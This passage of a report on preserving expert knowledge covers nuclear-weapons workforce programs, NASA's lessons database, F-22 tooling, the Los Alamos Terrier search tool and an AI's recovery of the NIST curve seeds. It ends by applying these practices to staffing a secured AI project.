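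The third reply is that a merger could pool knowledge that companies now hide from each other. If three developers each had three people with the same skill, the merged project would start with nine. Under the takeover example's assumptions, with people deciding separately, the chance of losing all nine is 0.51⁹, or about 0.2 percent, compared with 13 percent for losing all three at one developer. Staff could also tell each other about failed experiments, which might save them months of work.

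A merged project would gain knowledge only if it kept the extra people and let them talk to each other. A manager who saw nine people doing the work of three might cut the duplicates to save money, which would leave the project more vulnerable to later departures. Strict compartments could also split the nine into groups that aren't allowed to compare notes. A merged project with loose internal rules, closer to wartime Los Alamos than to Oak Ridge, has the best chance of gaining knowledge, but it would also expose more to any spy who got inside.

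### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Much of this debate relies on nuclear history. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) observes that the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons has won out over dozens of others. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons finds the comparison useful for showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president who can order a nuclear launch or a chief executive who can release a model. But a launch could kill multitudes within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when people use it maliciously. She also cites two experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world compares to the public release of a widely usable technology that others can improve.

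AI development could lose know-how in some of the same ways as nuclear weapons work. Both depend on a fairly small number of people with long practice, and full-scale trials are too expensive to repeat often. In both, restricting who may learn a skill also restricts who can replace the people who have it. The decline of Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 shows that a government can have the laboratory and the files and still lose much of its capability when people leave for better prospects.

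The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to a takeover, however, because it created most of its knowledge in secret from the start. General Groves gathered scientists for a new task, and the war gave them strong reasons to accept his rules. A government that took over AI in 2026 would have to impose secrecy on companies with established staff, customers and habits, and on knowledge that had already spread to other countries. The Astute program is a closer precedent because it also moved responsibility between a government and private companies.

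Bombs and AI models also differ as products. A state that lost its bomb designers would still control the scarce material a bomb needs, and a thief with the drawings would have to find some. Someone who stole a model's weights could run them on any sufficiently powerful computers, so theft is a bigger danger for AI than it was for the bomb. But the original owner would still have a working model, which, unlike a stored warhead, can help recover lost skills.

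Nuclear weapons are also unusual in how much of their production the government directs. Most military technology depends on an open industrial base, and only the last steps are secret. An air force can keep an aircraft's design secret without classifying steelmaking or electricity. If the secret part of military AI is mainly how agencies adapt a commercial model and what data they give it, the government could restrict that part and leave general training methods with companies that use them every day. This restriction would protect much less if the general model were itself the weapon, as Ackerman and some of the people Harris and Harris interviewed believe.

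## Retention through people, practice and apprenticeship

People who use a method every day preserve it without planning to. When the work is rare or secret, managers have to arrange for newcomers to learn it and for experts to stay in practice. The American nuclear weapons sites have tried many ways of doing this. They publish participation figures and favourable comments from the staff who run the programs, but they have seldom measured whether participants do better work afterwards.

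### The Chiles Commission

In the late 1990s Congress asked the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) how the weapons sites could recruit and keep skilled staff now that nuclear testing had ended. It is usually called the Chiles Commission, after its chairman, the retired admiral Henry Chiles. Its eight members, mostly scientists and retired officers, visited the sites, met more than 1,000 employees in small groups and received 5,733 replies to a survey of 10,700 workers.

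Thirty-four percent of the weapons workforce was over 50, compared with just over 20 percent of scientists and engineers nationally. At Los Alamos and Livermore, more than 60 percent of the nuclear designers were between 50 and 65. Most sites had shrunk by hiring few people and encouraging older workers to retire early. Between 1993 and 1996, the Y-12 plant hired 60 people for weapons work while more than 1,200 left. In 2000, the plant had to start relearning how to make Fogbank.

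The commission made 12 recommendations. It called for long-term hiring plans for critical skills, more freedom for contractors to offer competitive pay, and faster clearances. It wanted faster clearances because managers were giving recruits waiting for clearance unclassified work, often unrelated to the jobs they had been hired for. Other recommendations covered training, practice and the use of former employees.

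The age figures are measurements, but the recommendations are the judgment of experienced people who could not test them. One commissioner was an assistant to Livermore's director and another had run its nuclear design work, so both may have been inclined to value the laboratories' skills highly.

Later reviews found similar problems. In 2001 a stockpile review panel chaired by John S. Foster told the Senate of "deep morale and personnel problems". In 2008 Chiles led another task force, which made 23 major recommendations and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, faulted every organization involved. Its proposals included a staff exchange to keep the remaining talent in the field.

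NNSA's workforce planning was still incomplete in 2026. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) found that the agency had collected its sites' estimates of the scientific and engineering workforce they would need over 20 years, but had not fully assessed the cost of that workforce and had no plans to. Officials said they had concentrated on buildings because of a deadline. NNSA has since outlined how it will respond. Officials may never have fully tried the Chiles Commission's remedies, so the persistence of these problems doesn't show that the remedies failed.

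### Courses for designers and engineers

A new weapons designer learns mainly by working beside an experienced one. In 1996 Los Alamos added a formal course, the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS). It lasts three years and has 10 to 15 students, who spend up to 20 hours a week on it alongside their jobs.

The course described in *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025) may bring together engineers, chemists and several kinds of physicist, so the teachers first help students find out what they don't know. Much of the course covers the computer codes that simulate a weapon. Students learn to estimate the answer before running a simulation and to check the result against a rough calculation. This should help guard against overconfidence in codes, which veterans remembered from the pause in testing after 1958. In the final year, each student writes a thesis on a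 current or possible future problem with a weapon and defends it before a panel that passes or fails them.

The panel's verdict is the closest thing to a measured result, but Laird gives no pass rate. A pass shows that the student's argument convinced the panel, but the argument could still be wrong.

It is also unclear whether TITANS speeds up learning. Leslie Sherrill, a Los Alamos physicist, told Gibson that weapons design physicists need "5 to 10 years to become truly productive". MacKenzie and Spinardi had heard almost the same estimate from designers before TITANS existed. If the course had greatly shortened the apprenticeship, the estimate should have fallen. But the end of testing may have made the job harder to learn, and both estimates are insiders' impressions.

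At the full 20 hours a week, TITANS takes up about a year and a half of each student's working time. For a class of 10 to 15, that is 15 to 22 years of work, not counting the instructors' time.

Sandia's Weapon Intern Program covers the weapons complex more broadly. Participants have one to ten years of experience and a high-level clearance, and they come from production plants and the armed forces as well as the laboratories. *Weapon Intern Program* (Whitley and Schoof, 2012) describes a year that began with coursework, including 268 hours of class projects and almost 200 hours of visits to other weapons sites and military bases. In the second half, each participant joined a team working on a current weapons project.

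The visits may be as useful as the lessons. An engineer from the Kansas City plant, which makes weapon parts, said her site rarely deals with the service members responsible for the finished weapons (Sandia Lab News' *30th class completes Weapon Intern Program* (2025)). Need-to-know rules make it hard to learn whom to ask about a problem, and a year of meeting people at other sites partly makes up for that.

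Whitley and Schoof also listed the later jobs of Air Force officers who had taken the course. Most were in nuclear weapons or missile work, though two ran officer training units at universities and one managed conventional munitions. The Air Force gives graduates of the course preference for nuclear jobs, so the list mostly reflects that policy rather than how well the course prepares people for the work.

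Nevan Shearer, who runs the Sandia course, said in Sandia Lab News (2024) that graduates often advance to leadership roles. That may well be true, but ambitious employees are more likely to join a demanding course and might have been promoted without it. Pantex's *Weapon Intern Program offers insight, opportunity* also acknowledges that the program takes employees away from their jobs for nearly a year. The class of 2025 had 23 graduates, so it took roughly 23 years of staff time, though some of that time may have gone into useful projects.

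Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes extensive mentoring and a wide range of courses, but only in general terms. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, judged that neither Livermore's working environment nor its data system encouraged people to pass on tacit knowledge. Her paper is weak evidence, since she was a nurse by profession and wrote it as a student at the Air War College. She also claimed that the Department of Energy had not recognized the risk of losing tacit knowledge, although the department's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise* lists a plan on the subject from 1996.

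| Course | Activity count | Testimony | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TITANS | 10 to 15 students | An instructor says students liked a trial of online teaching | Thesis passed or failed; no rate given |
| Sandia's Weapon Intern Program | More than 600 graduates since 1998 | Its manager says graduates often become leaders | Later jobs of Air Force graduates |
| Los Alamos's Nuclear Fundamentals Orientation | 4,000 employees since 2019 | Its instructor says old concepts can prompt new ideas | None reported |
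| Livermore's training courses | Many courses updated in 2025 | The laboratory calls its mentoring extensive | None reported |

The Chiles Commission had found in 1999, when TITANS and the Sandia course were new, that nobody had critically assessed what either taught or decided how to measure its success. It therefore asked the laboratories to find such measures before offering the courses more widely.

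### Continued practice

Courses and interviews pass on only what experts are aware of knowing, and interviewers can ask only about things that seem important. When people carry out the whole job with today's staff, materials and equipment, something may go wrong and expose a gap in their knowledge. Fogbank's original makers could not have told an interviewer about the impurity, but a trial batch in the idle pilot plant might have revealed it.

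Practice exposes missing knowledge only if it includes the step that requires it. The Chiles Commission warned that the small experiments that replaced nuclear tests used some of the skills a test requires but not others, such as placing measuring instruments in a deep borehole. It expected such skills to erode if nobody used them, and recommended special exercises and regular checks on whether the country could still conduct a test.

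Design exercises have a similar limit. The Reliable Replacement Warhead gave designers practice, but a project that ends on paper can't show whether a factory can still make the parts. The Stockpile Responsiveness Program, which Congress created in 2015, is meant to go further by having NNSA continually exercise every stage of weapons work, from first concept to production, and give younger designers direct experience of each. Under the program, NNSA can build prototypes and test them in flight without a nuclear explosion.

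The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that wants the United States to be able to develop new warheads promptly, found that study after study had recommended exercising the full range of design, engineering and production skills. It complained that successive administrations had not given this enough priority. These recommendations do not establish how much skill such exercises preserve, which would require comparing teams with and without them.

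The best quantitative evidence that practice helps organizations retain knowledge comes from the Lockheed and ambulance studies. The architectural engineering firm lost almost none of its knowledge, which suggests that designers may need less practice than machinists do.

The forgetting model gives a rough estimate of the labour that low-rate production could save. Suppose a factory has been running steadily, with Benkard's values of 0.96 for monthly retention and 0.63 for the effect of experience on labour. If it stops for five years, the next unit will take about 4.7 times as much labour as before. If it runs at a tenth of its normal rate instead, the next unit will take about three times as much. That saving may not justify five years of running costs. The stronger reason to keep a line going, which the formula leaves out, is that its staff would notice if a supplier changed a material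 or a step stopped working.

Real projects provide the most complete practice. Gibson notes that the W93, a submarine warhead Los Alamos is designing, is the country's first new weapon in nearly 30 years. NNSA now has five warhead modernization programs, which GAO says cost from about $100 million to $28 billion each. No government would spend that much just to keep its designers in practice. Governments start these programs for military reasons, so a manager can't rely on one being available when a skill starts to fade.

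Smaller experiments cost less, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2022) uses their results to check designers' judgment and train the next generation. But some take so long that people get few chances to learn from them. The laboratory's spring 2026 magazine describes an unusually troubled experiment on mock weapon components that started in 2017 and took eight years to carry out. An engineer who joined such a project straight from university would be about 30 before finding out whether the plan had worked.

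### Retirees and a workers' reserve

The Chiles Commission also proposed a paid reserve of former staff, modelled on the military's, for jobs that take years to learn. Members would keep their clearances and come back for a week or two each year to do real work beside current staff. They would be paid extra for staying available.

Fifty reservists would supply one to two person-years of work a year, so the main costs would probably be the availability payments and the clearances. Because reservists would stay cleared, a plant could also consult them about classified faults. The commission found that several sites already brought back retirees. None had a plan for recalling trained people who had moved to other jobs, even when they still worked at the same site.

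Retirees can teach as well as fill gaps. The commission suggested pairing them with new employees, because the remaining experts were too busy to train everyone. But some current employees complained that returning retirees preferred to do the work themselves. This solves the immediate problem, but the newcomer gets no practice and the site will need the retiree again.

Phased retirement is meant to avoid the gap between leaving and returning by having an expert work part-time and train a successor before leaving for good. A 2012 law allows US federal employees to work half-time on these terms and generally requires them to spend a fifth of their hours mentoring, or about four hours a week. But most people in the nuclear weapons complex work for contractors, so the law doesn't cover them. Four hours a week is also very little for a skill that takes years to learn. The arrangement works best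 when it starts well before the expert wants to stop.

### Scoring the risk of each departure

No organization can train a successor for everyone, so managers need to decide whose knowledge is most at risk. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned American utility with several nuclear power plants, developed a simple way to do this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published it in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006).

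Managers at the Tennessee Valley Authority score each employee from 1 to 5 on how soon the person is likely to retire, and again from 1 to 5 on how hard the position would be to fill, then multiply the two scores. The scales appear in training slides from ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste.

| Score | Expected retirement | Knowledge the position requires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This fiscal year or next | Critical and unique; undocumented; 3 to 5 years of training; no ready replacement |
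| 4 | Third fiscal year | Critical; partly documented or held by a few others; 2 to 4 years of training |
| 3 | Fourth fiscal year | Important; documented or shared with colleagues; 1 to 2 years of training |
| 2 | Fifth fiscal year | Routine procedures; less than a year of training |
| 1 | Sixth fiscal year or later | Common skills that new employees already have |

Suppose only one technician knows how to align an instrument that a plant depends on, and she expects to retire in the third fiscal year. Her score is 4 × 5 = 20. A colleague is leaving this year, but up-to-date procedures cover his job, so he scores 5 × 2 = 10. Another set of ICTP slides shows that TVA treated totals from 20 to 25 as high priority. Managers should therefore deal with the technician first, although her colleague will leave sooner. They might pair her with a trainee, have her write a procedure, or redesign the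 instrument, and should then check whether the chosen measure worked.

Managers who rely on the scores can start training a successor too late. If the technician expected to retire in the fourth fiscal year, she would score only 15, yet her replacement might need five years of training. By the time her score reached 20, she would have at most three years left. The problem is worse for weapons designers, who take 5 to 10 years to train but get the lowest retirement score until five years before they leave. Managers could avoid this by comparing the years a person has left with the years a successor needs.

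The retirement scale also doesn't account for resignations. A 35-year-old specialist with an offer from a rival would score 1 for departure, however likely she was to accept it. And because managers score people one at a time, they may give two experts moderate scores because each can replace the other, but overlook that both will retire in the same year.

The evidence that the method works is thin. The publisher of the IAEA's updated guide, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017), says the method "has proved itself in nuclear power plants". Eskom, South Africa's power utility, still scores positions and likely departures in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024). This continued use shows that utilities find the method practical, but a better test would be whether departures with high scores later caused more errors or delays than those with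 low scores.

### An Australian defence study

Peter Massingham, a management scholar, carried out one of the few long studies of knowledge retention in a defence organization. Between 2008 and 2013 he worked with engineering and technical staff of the Australian Navy, many of whom were nearing retirement. Of the 150 people he invited, 118 took part. They attended workshops, tried out retention methods at work and answered an annual survey. *Knowledge data from measuring and managing the impact of lost organisational knowledge* (Massingham, 2011) reports that the survey had more than 1,000 questions and took over seven hours.

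*An evaluation of knowledge management tools* (Massingham, 2014) compared 16 methods. The best-rated group helped managers plan what knowledge the organization would need, and the next best helped them measure what it had. Methods for creating new knowledge did poorly. The greatest benefit was more objective decisions about future skills and how to fill gaps, which gives some support to systematic methods like TVA's. But many of the methods were hard to put into practice, mainly because it was difficult to get people to participate.

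*Measuring the impact of knowledge loss* (Massingham, 2018) reported that departures left the organization with slower work, inexperienced staff and longer training times. During the project, the organization became better at learning, and relations between staff and employer improved. However, the measured knowledge of remaining staff was stable overall, so they were unlikely to fill the gaps their colleagues had left. The program seems to have improved conditions for learning more than it replaced lost knowledge.

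Even the improvements are hard to credit to the program, because Massingham studied a single organization without a similar one for comparison. Changes in budgets, managers or workloads over the five years could also explain them. He also helped design the methods he was evaluating, and people willing to spend seven hours on a survey may have been unusually committed. Massingham and Massingham, in *Does knowledge management produce practical outcomes?*, found cost savings in the same project but acknowledged that the evidence for several other benefits was still undeveloped.

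A weapons laboratory could run a stronger test at little extra cost. If a course had more qualified applicants than places, the laboratory could select among them at random. Some years later, it could ask both those who were admitted and those who were not to predict the results of old nuclear tests they had not seen, and have reviewers mark the predictions without knowing who had taken the course.

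## Retention through records, archives and AI search tools

Courses and practice preserve know-how only while somebody can still teach it, whereas records can outlast everyone who has it and are easy to copy. Records preserve measurements, drawings, settings and test results well, and they can preserve the reasons for a decision if somebody writes them down in time.

Records also fail in predictable ways. Authors leave out what seems obvious to them, as the builders of the F-1 engine did with the adjustments they made by hand. A useful file may be stored among millions of others under a title nobody would think to search for. In a secret program, access rules may also keep the file from the person who needs it. Interviews with experts can reduce the omissions and better indexes make files easier to find, but fixing the access problem requires a decision about who needs to know.

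### The Los Alamos archive and its recordings

The National Security Research Center, the classified library at Los Alamos National Laboratory, dates from 2019. In its spring 2026 magazine, the laboratory describes a collection of tens of millions of items, run by librarians, archivists, historians and data engineers. The collection includes the production records from Rocky Flats. Demand for the library should be high, because more than half of the laboratory's staff have worked there for fewer than five years.

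Much of the collection is on paper. In a pilot project, a new high-speed scanner saved 36 hours of labour on six boxes of records. The laboratory expects the machine to eventually do the work of 8 to 10 ordinary scanners.

A separate team records what experts have never written down. In eight years it has made more than 100 videos, about one a month, mostly of longtime employees discussing processes and decisions. About 100 scientists and engineers left Los Alamos each year between 1993 and 1996. If people now leave at a similar rate, the team records only a small share of them. It also depends on volunteers, many of whom come forward shortly before they retire, so an expert who leaves suddenly for another job may never make a recording.

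A film of an expert at work can convey some of what Collins called ostensive knowledge, and conveys more of it than a film of the expert talking. Neither lets viewers interrupt to ask why the expert did something.

### The W93 package

Every member of the team designing the W93 warhead must complete an online package called a Technical Development Card. It collects material on earlier weapons and the W93, with questions that test newcomers' understanding. Its builders estimate that it saves each newcomer 55 hours of searching, or about seven working days. Jocelyn Widmer, who leads the work, has heard many employees say that it takes at least three years to know the laboratory, so the package shortens that period by about 1 percent.

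The W93 team is also documenting its decisions, and how it reached them, while the design is under way. Dominic Simone, an engineer on the team, expects this to save time on the next weapon. Nobody can test his prediction for years, but it is sensible to document decisions while the engineers still remember the alternatives they rejected.

### How Terrier works

Terrier is an AI tool that searches more than two million documents on the laboratory's classified network. Its managers calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of documents by hand. Even if this rough figure is several times too high, a hundred cataloguers would need years to finish.

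The tool prepares and searches documents in several steps:

1. **Collection.** Terrier draws on several stores of documents that staff used to search separately, including shared drives and an online vault.
2. **Scanning.** Character-recognition software turns typed and handwritten pages into searchable text. Older software often misread them, which produced bad index entries, so the team has spent the past two years rescanning documents with better tools.
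3. **Summaries.** A large language model summarizes each document, picks out keywords and extracts details that describe the file.
4. **Knowledge graph.** The software connects the document to a map of weapons concepts and the relations between them. Weapons experts can review what the model adds to the map.
5. **Access groups.** As each document enters the system, the software links it to the groups of people who have a need to know its contents.
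6. **Retrieval.** A user types a question into a chat window. Terrier finds relevant documents and bases its answer on them, with links to the originals, and the user can ask follow-up questions.
7. **Access checks.** Users may see only those files for which they have both the clearance and the need to know.

Bartman (2025) explains in *Mapping knowledge for machines* that physicists, engineers and manufacturers may use different words for the same thing. The knowledge graph addresses this problem, which better scanning cannot solve. Craig Blackhart, an engineer who worked on the graph, gives the example of searching for "stinky pizza". An ordinary search finds only pages with those words, while a system that connects smell with types of cheese can also find a recipe that mentions gorgonzola.

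Engineers built the first version of the graph through laborious interviews with weapons experts. Language models have since made the indexing much faster, but the original graph depended on those experts' knowledge. A program that waits until its experts have gone would have to build a graph without them, and it would also have to wait for the software. By 2025, Blackhart and his colleagues had been working on their graph for most of a decade. A 2021 Los Alamos National Laboratory project record already required the tool's forerunner to understand ordinary language and enforce need to know.

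Like other language models, Terrier can make things up. In *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI*, a set of slides from Los Alamos, Ham (2026) lists preventing such "hallucinations" among the project's challenges, along with funding, hardware and the design of the classified network. Users can check an answer by following Terrier's links to the original documents, but the links don't help if Terrier misses the right document. If the software indexed only 1 percent of two million documents badly, 20,000 would be hard to find, and users would have no way of telling which.

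The laboratory has published how many documents Terrier covers, but not how often it finds the right one. Terrier covers two million documents, at most about a tenth of a collection of tens of millions, though the team plans to add more. Ham expected to connect Terrier soon to Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. According to NNSA (2025), Venado already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network, so staff can use commercial models without sending secret files outside.

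Ham says Terrier's "number one mission" is security and the enforcement of need to know. The tool can therefore find a forgotten file for someone already entitled to read it, but it cannot give anyone new access. An engineer may get no result because the answer is in another group's files, and conclude that no answer exists. The laboratory could have Terrier show her that another group holds something relevant and whom to ask, but in some programs even the existence of a file is secret. Searches would fail this way more often if group lists were too narrow or out of date, so maintaining the lists matters as much as the quality of the search.

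### NASA's lessons-learned database

Terrier can index documents that people wrote for other purposes. NASA instead asks managers to write new material for its Lessons Learned Information System. It started the system on paper in 1992 to help projects learn from each other's successes and mistakes, and moved it online two years later. Most of the system was open to the public, so secrecy does not explain its difficulties.

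GAO audited NASA's lessons-learned database in 2002. Only 23 percent of the managers GAO surveyed had ever entered a lesson, although NASA required them to share lessons regularly. According to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002), the managers found the database hard to search and short of useful material. They were also busy and reluctant to discuss past mistakes.

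NASA accepted GAO's recommendations and improved the search function. Ten years later, its internal auditors questioned the managers of 28 science and space flight projects launched between 2005 and 2011. Sixteen had used the database during their project, and 12 had contributed to it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) concluded that the system was "of diminishing and questionable value" and doubted that it was worth the $782,000 a year NASA spent on it. The agency's chief engineer agreed that the system was not working as designed but still considered it a worthwhile investment.

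More money did not seem to produce more lessons. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for the work and contributed 35 lessons ($2,000 each), while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five (about $94,000 each). The real difference was smaller, because Glenn's money also paid for knowledge sharing across the agency and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory added its own funds. Still, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory was the only site that contributed consistently from 2005 to 2010.

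NASA had also weakened its rules on submitting lessons. Until 2007 managers had to submit them throughout a project, for example at major milestones. After that they could wait until the project ended, when memories had faded and some staff had presumably moved on. In 2009 senior officials urged managers to hold workshops as soon as they finished each part of a project, but the chief engineer saw no measurable improvement.

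Six of NASA's ten centers did not link lessons to their engineering or management standards. Engineers following a standard would have seen a linked lesson even if they had no reason to search a separate database.

Both audits measured use rather than benefit. One lesson that prevented the loss of a spacecraft would pay for the database many times over, even if most managers never opened it. But the auditors' findings give little reason to expect that the manager who needed that lesson would have found it. A tool like Terrier might help with the search problem, but it would not address the reluctance to admit mistakes, which kept some lessons from being written.

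### The F-22's stored tools

The Air Force preserved production tools as well as documents when it stopped buying the F-22, a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin. In April 2009 the defense secretary announced that production would end at 187 aircraft. Some members of Congress hoped to reverse the decision, so Congress asked for a plan to store the tools in case production resumed.

The Air Force needed some of the F-22 tools anyway to repair the existing fleet. RAND's *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (2011) estimated that keeping the rest would add a one-time cost of $17 million and a very small annual cost. The Air Force stored the main production tools in a warehouse at Sierra Army Depot in California, where it could also use them to make spare parts.

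Keeping tools does not preserve the skill of using them. RAND also considered "smartbooks", records meant to preserve what the workforce had learned, but the section heading is phrased as a question about whether they would mitigate the loss.

In 2016 the Air Force studied what it would take to restart F-22 production. Rogoway and Trevithick obtained the study through a records request and reported on it in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret* (2018). About 95 percent of the production tools were still available, but the plants either no longer existed or were being used for other aircraft. The Air Force estimated start-up costs of nearly $9.9 billion, not including the cost of building the aircraft.

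| Start-up item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refurbishing production tools | $228 million | 2% |
| Requalifying suppliers of parts and materials | $1,218 million | 12% |
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5,768 million | 58% |
| Other restart costs | $1,156 million | 12% |
| Additional government costs | $1,498 million | 15% |

*Costs in 2016 dollars. Shares do not add up to 100 because of rounding.*

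Restarting F-22 production and building 194 new aircraft would have cost about $50.3 billion in total. In 2017 the Air Force secretary said there were no plans to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*.

Storing the tools cost little and seems to have worked, but it dealt with a small part of the problem. More than half of the start-up cost came from redesign. The radar and engine were out of production, the software needed replacing, and the study's estimate included money for a fourth system in case something else turned out to be obsolete. Perfect records of the old radar would not have reduced the redesign cost much if nobody still made its components.

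RAND's 2011 study gave a much lower estimate. An Air Force summary quoted by FlightGlobal put its one-time start-up costs at $300 million to $500 million for a run of 75 aircraft. The 2016 figure is about $2.6 billion, even excluding the redesign and additional government costs. The increase is not a measure of lost knowledge, because the two studies assumed different production runs and suppliers had left in the meantime. Rogoway and Trevithick also suspected that the Air Force had settled on its conclusion before the 2016 study began. That study warned repeatedly that a restart would compete for money with the F-35, a newer fighter.

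The price estimates are also of little use for measuring lost skill. In the study, the cost of each new F-22 was projected to fall about 5 percent over the run, from about $216 million to $206 million. If labour per plane falls by 20 percent each time total output doubles, a workforce that remembered all 187 earlier planes would cut its labour per plane by about 20 percent while building 194 more, and one that started from nothing would cut it by about 80 percent. Labour is only part of the price, but so small a fall suggests that the Air Force did not model relearning in much detail. Since the line never reopened, nobody found out how much the smartbooks would have helped.

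### The lost origin of the NIST curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI model recovered knowledge that a secret agency had forgotten and could not find in its files. The knowledge concerned ECDSA, a widely used method of signing digital messages that relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of standard curves in 2000, each with a 20-byte string called a seed. Anyone could run the seed through a fixed scrambling function and check that the result determined part of the curve.

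This check did not show where the seed came from. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce curves it could secretly break.

Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, was thought to have made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves in 1997 by scrambling an English sentence. According to Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023), he later tried to reconstruct them to show that they were harmless, but had forgotten the sentence. One account, quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), suggested it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Bob Reiter, who had written the program, did not remember the details, and nobody could find an archive. Weis asked NIST for its records, and the agency replied that it had none (*Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*,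 2019). Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty of about $12,000 for the sentence.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's model, Claude, without mentioning the theory about a phrase. Claude solved it in under half an hour. Leaving out the theory may have helped, since it had led human searchers to look for a phrase that never existed, but a single success cannot show how much.

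The NSA actually generated the seeds with an ordinary program, which used the time on the computer's clock to start drand48, a standard random number generator. The program produced 20 bytes at a time, tested whether they gave a valid curve, and tried again if they did not. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, it started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the published seed was its 1,842nd attempt. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program to verify this (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

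His result also makes a hidden weakness much less plausible. Even if the NSA could have picked any starting time in 1997 and 1998, it would have had only about a billion seeds to choose from, and the attack critics had described needed roughly a trillion times as many.

### Why the seeds were recoverable

Once somebody suspects that a particular generator was started from a clock time, the remaining search is small enough for a computer to complete. Among the published seeds that Valsorda lists, the one for a curve called P-224 took the most attempts, 7,026. Checking that many attempts for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years means generating about 440 billion strings.

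A match would also settle the question. There are about 10^48 possible 20-byte strings, so the chance that a wrong theory would produce a given seed by accident during that search is less than one in 10^36. Readers could check Claude's answer without trusting Claude, Anthropic or anyone's memory. This matters because Solinas was the best possible witness and his recollection was sincere.

Engineers can rarely search for a lost manufacturing process this way. A process with ten settings, each with five plausible values, has about 9.8 million possible combinations. That is far fewer than the strings in the seed search, but if each trial batch takes a week, one production line would need almost 190,000 years to try every combination. Engineers can recover some processes because they use chemistry and experience to rule out most combinations. They can still fail if the important factor is missing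 from their list, as the impurity in Fogbank would have been.

The check is also less exact, because two batches of a material are never identical, and one that passes every available test may still age badly or fail in use. No full test of a warhead's nuclear parts has been available since 1992. Engineers therefore have to decide how closely two batches must match, which takes some of the judgment they may have lost.

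Finally, Valsorda could use a correct answer about the seeds as soon as he had written the code to run the recovered method. The physicists in Glasgow, by contrast, had a correct description of how to hang a sapphire crystal but still needed someone from Moscow to show them how carefully to do it.

The recovery is incomplete even for the seeds. The reconstructed program finds about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published. Valsorda and others looked for a rule that would explain the missing half but found none. He suspects that one of the original programs may have had a bug.

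## Applying retention practices to a secured AI project

Anyone can check the recovered origin of the NIST seeds, but little of an AI project's know-how could be searched for and confirmed so exactly if it were lost. The project therefore has to decide in advance what to keep, who should hold it, and how much exposure to accept in return.

In the table, "tested elsewhere" means organizations outside AI have used the practice and somebody has described the results, though rarely with a comparison group. "Inferred" means the support for the practice comes from reasoning from other evidence.

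| Practice | Basis | What a spy gains | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several holders, in at least two teams | Inferred | More people to recruit | Add holders only for skills that are slow to relearn |
| Run logs with failures and reasons | Some AI developers use them | A list of dead ends, which could save a rival months | Let staff read entries but not copy them in bulk |
| Archives that can be restarted | One leading developer has promised to keep weights; open projects release more | The model and its recipe together | Store the parts separately and require two keys |
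| Records of agents' decisions | AI researchers use early versions | A detailed account of current methods | Keep them in the compartment that did the work |
| Internal journal, reviewed across compartments | Inferred | Findings from several compartments | Circulate titles widely and full articles narrowly |
| Paired handovers | Tested elsewhere | More people who know each skill | Clear successors before training them |
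| Re-creation drill | Inferred | People who know a whole recipe, and a list of weak points | Use an older, smaller model |

### Choosing the number of holders

Extra holders protect a skill, but each one takes time to train and might leak it. A manager can compare these effects by expressing them all in weeks of delay to the project:

expected cost = L × p^n + k × n

As before, p is the chance that a given one of the n holders leaves before a replacement is ready. L is the delay if all of them leave and the project has to relearn the skill, and k is the training time and leak risk that each holder adds.

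Suppose p is 0.3 and training a holder delays the project by 0.3 weeks. Each holder also has a 1 percent chance of causing a leak that would shorten the project's lead by 20 weeks. Then k is 0.3 + 0.01 × 20, or 0.5 weeks.

A newcomer with good logs might need two weeks to learn how to adjust a filter that removes duplicate documents, but could need a year to learn how to judge which small experiments will still work at full size.

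| Holders | Expected cost, two-week skill | Expected cost, one-year skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 weeks | 16.1 weeks |
| 2 | 1.2 weeks | 5.7 weeks |
| 3 | 1.6 weeks | 2.9 weeks |
| 4 | 2.0 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| 5 | 2.5 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

*Illustrative figures.*

One holder is enough for the filter, although a second adds so little to the expected loss that a manager might want one to cover illness. The slower skill needs four holders. If a leak of that skill would set the project back 100 weeks instead of 20, the best number falls to three. If p rises to 51 percent, as in the takeover example, the best number is six, and the project would have to train the extra people before the takeover.

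If there is also a 5 percent chance that a whole team leaves together, the expected delay from losing the slow skill is about three weeks when all four holders are in one team, and just under one week when they are split evenly between two teams. The second team has to use the skill regularly, or its holders will lose practice. Agents that run on the same weights should count as one holder at most.

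### Run logs that explain failures

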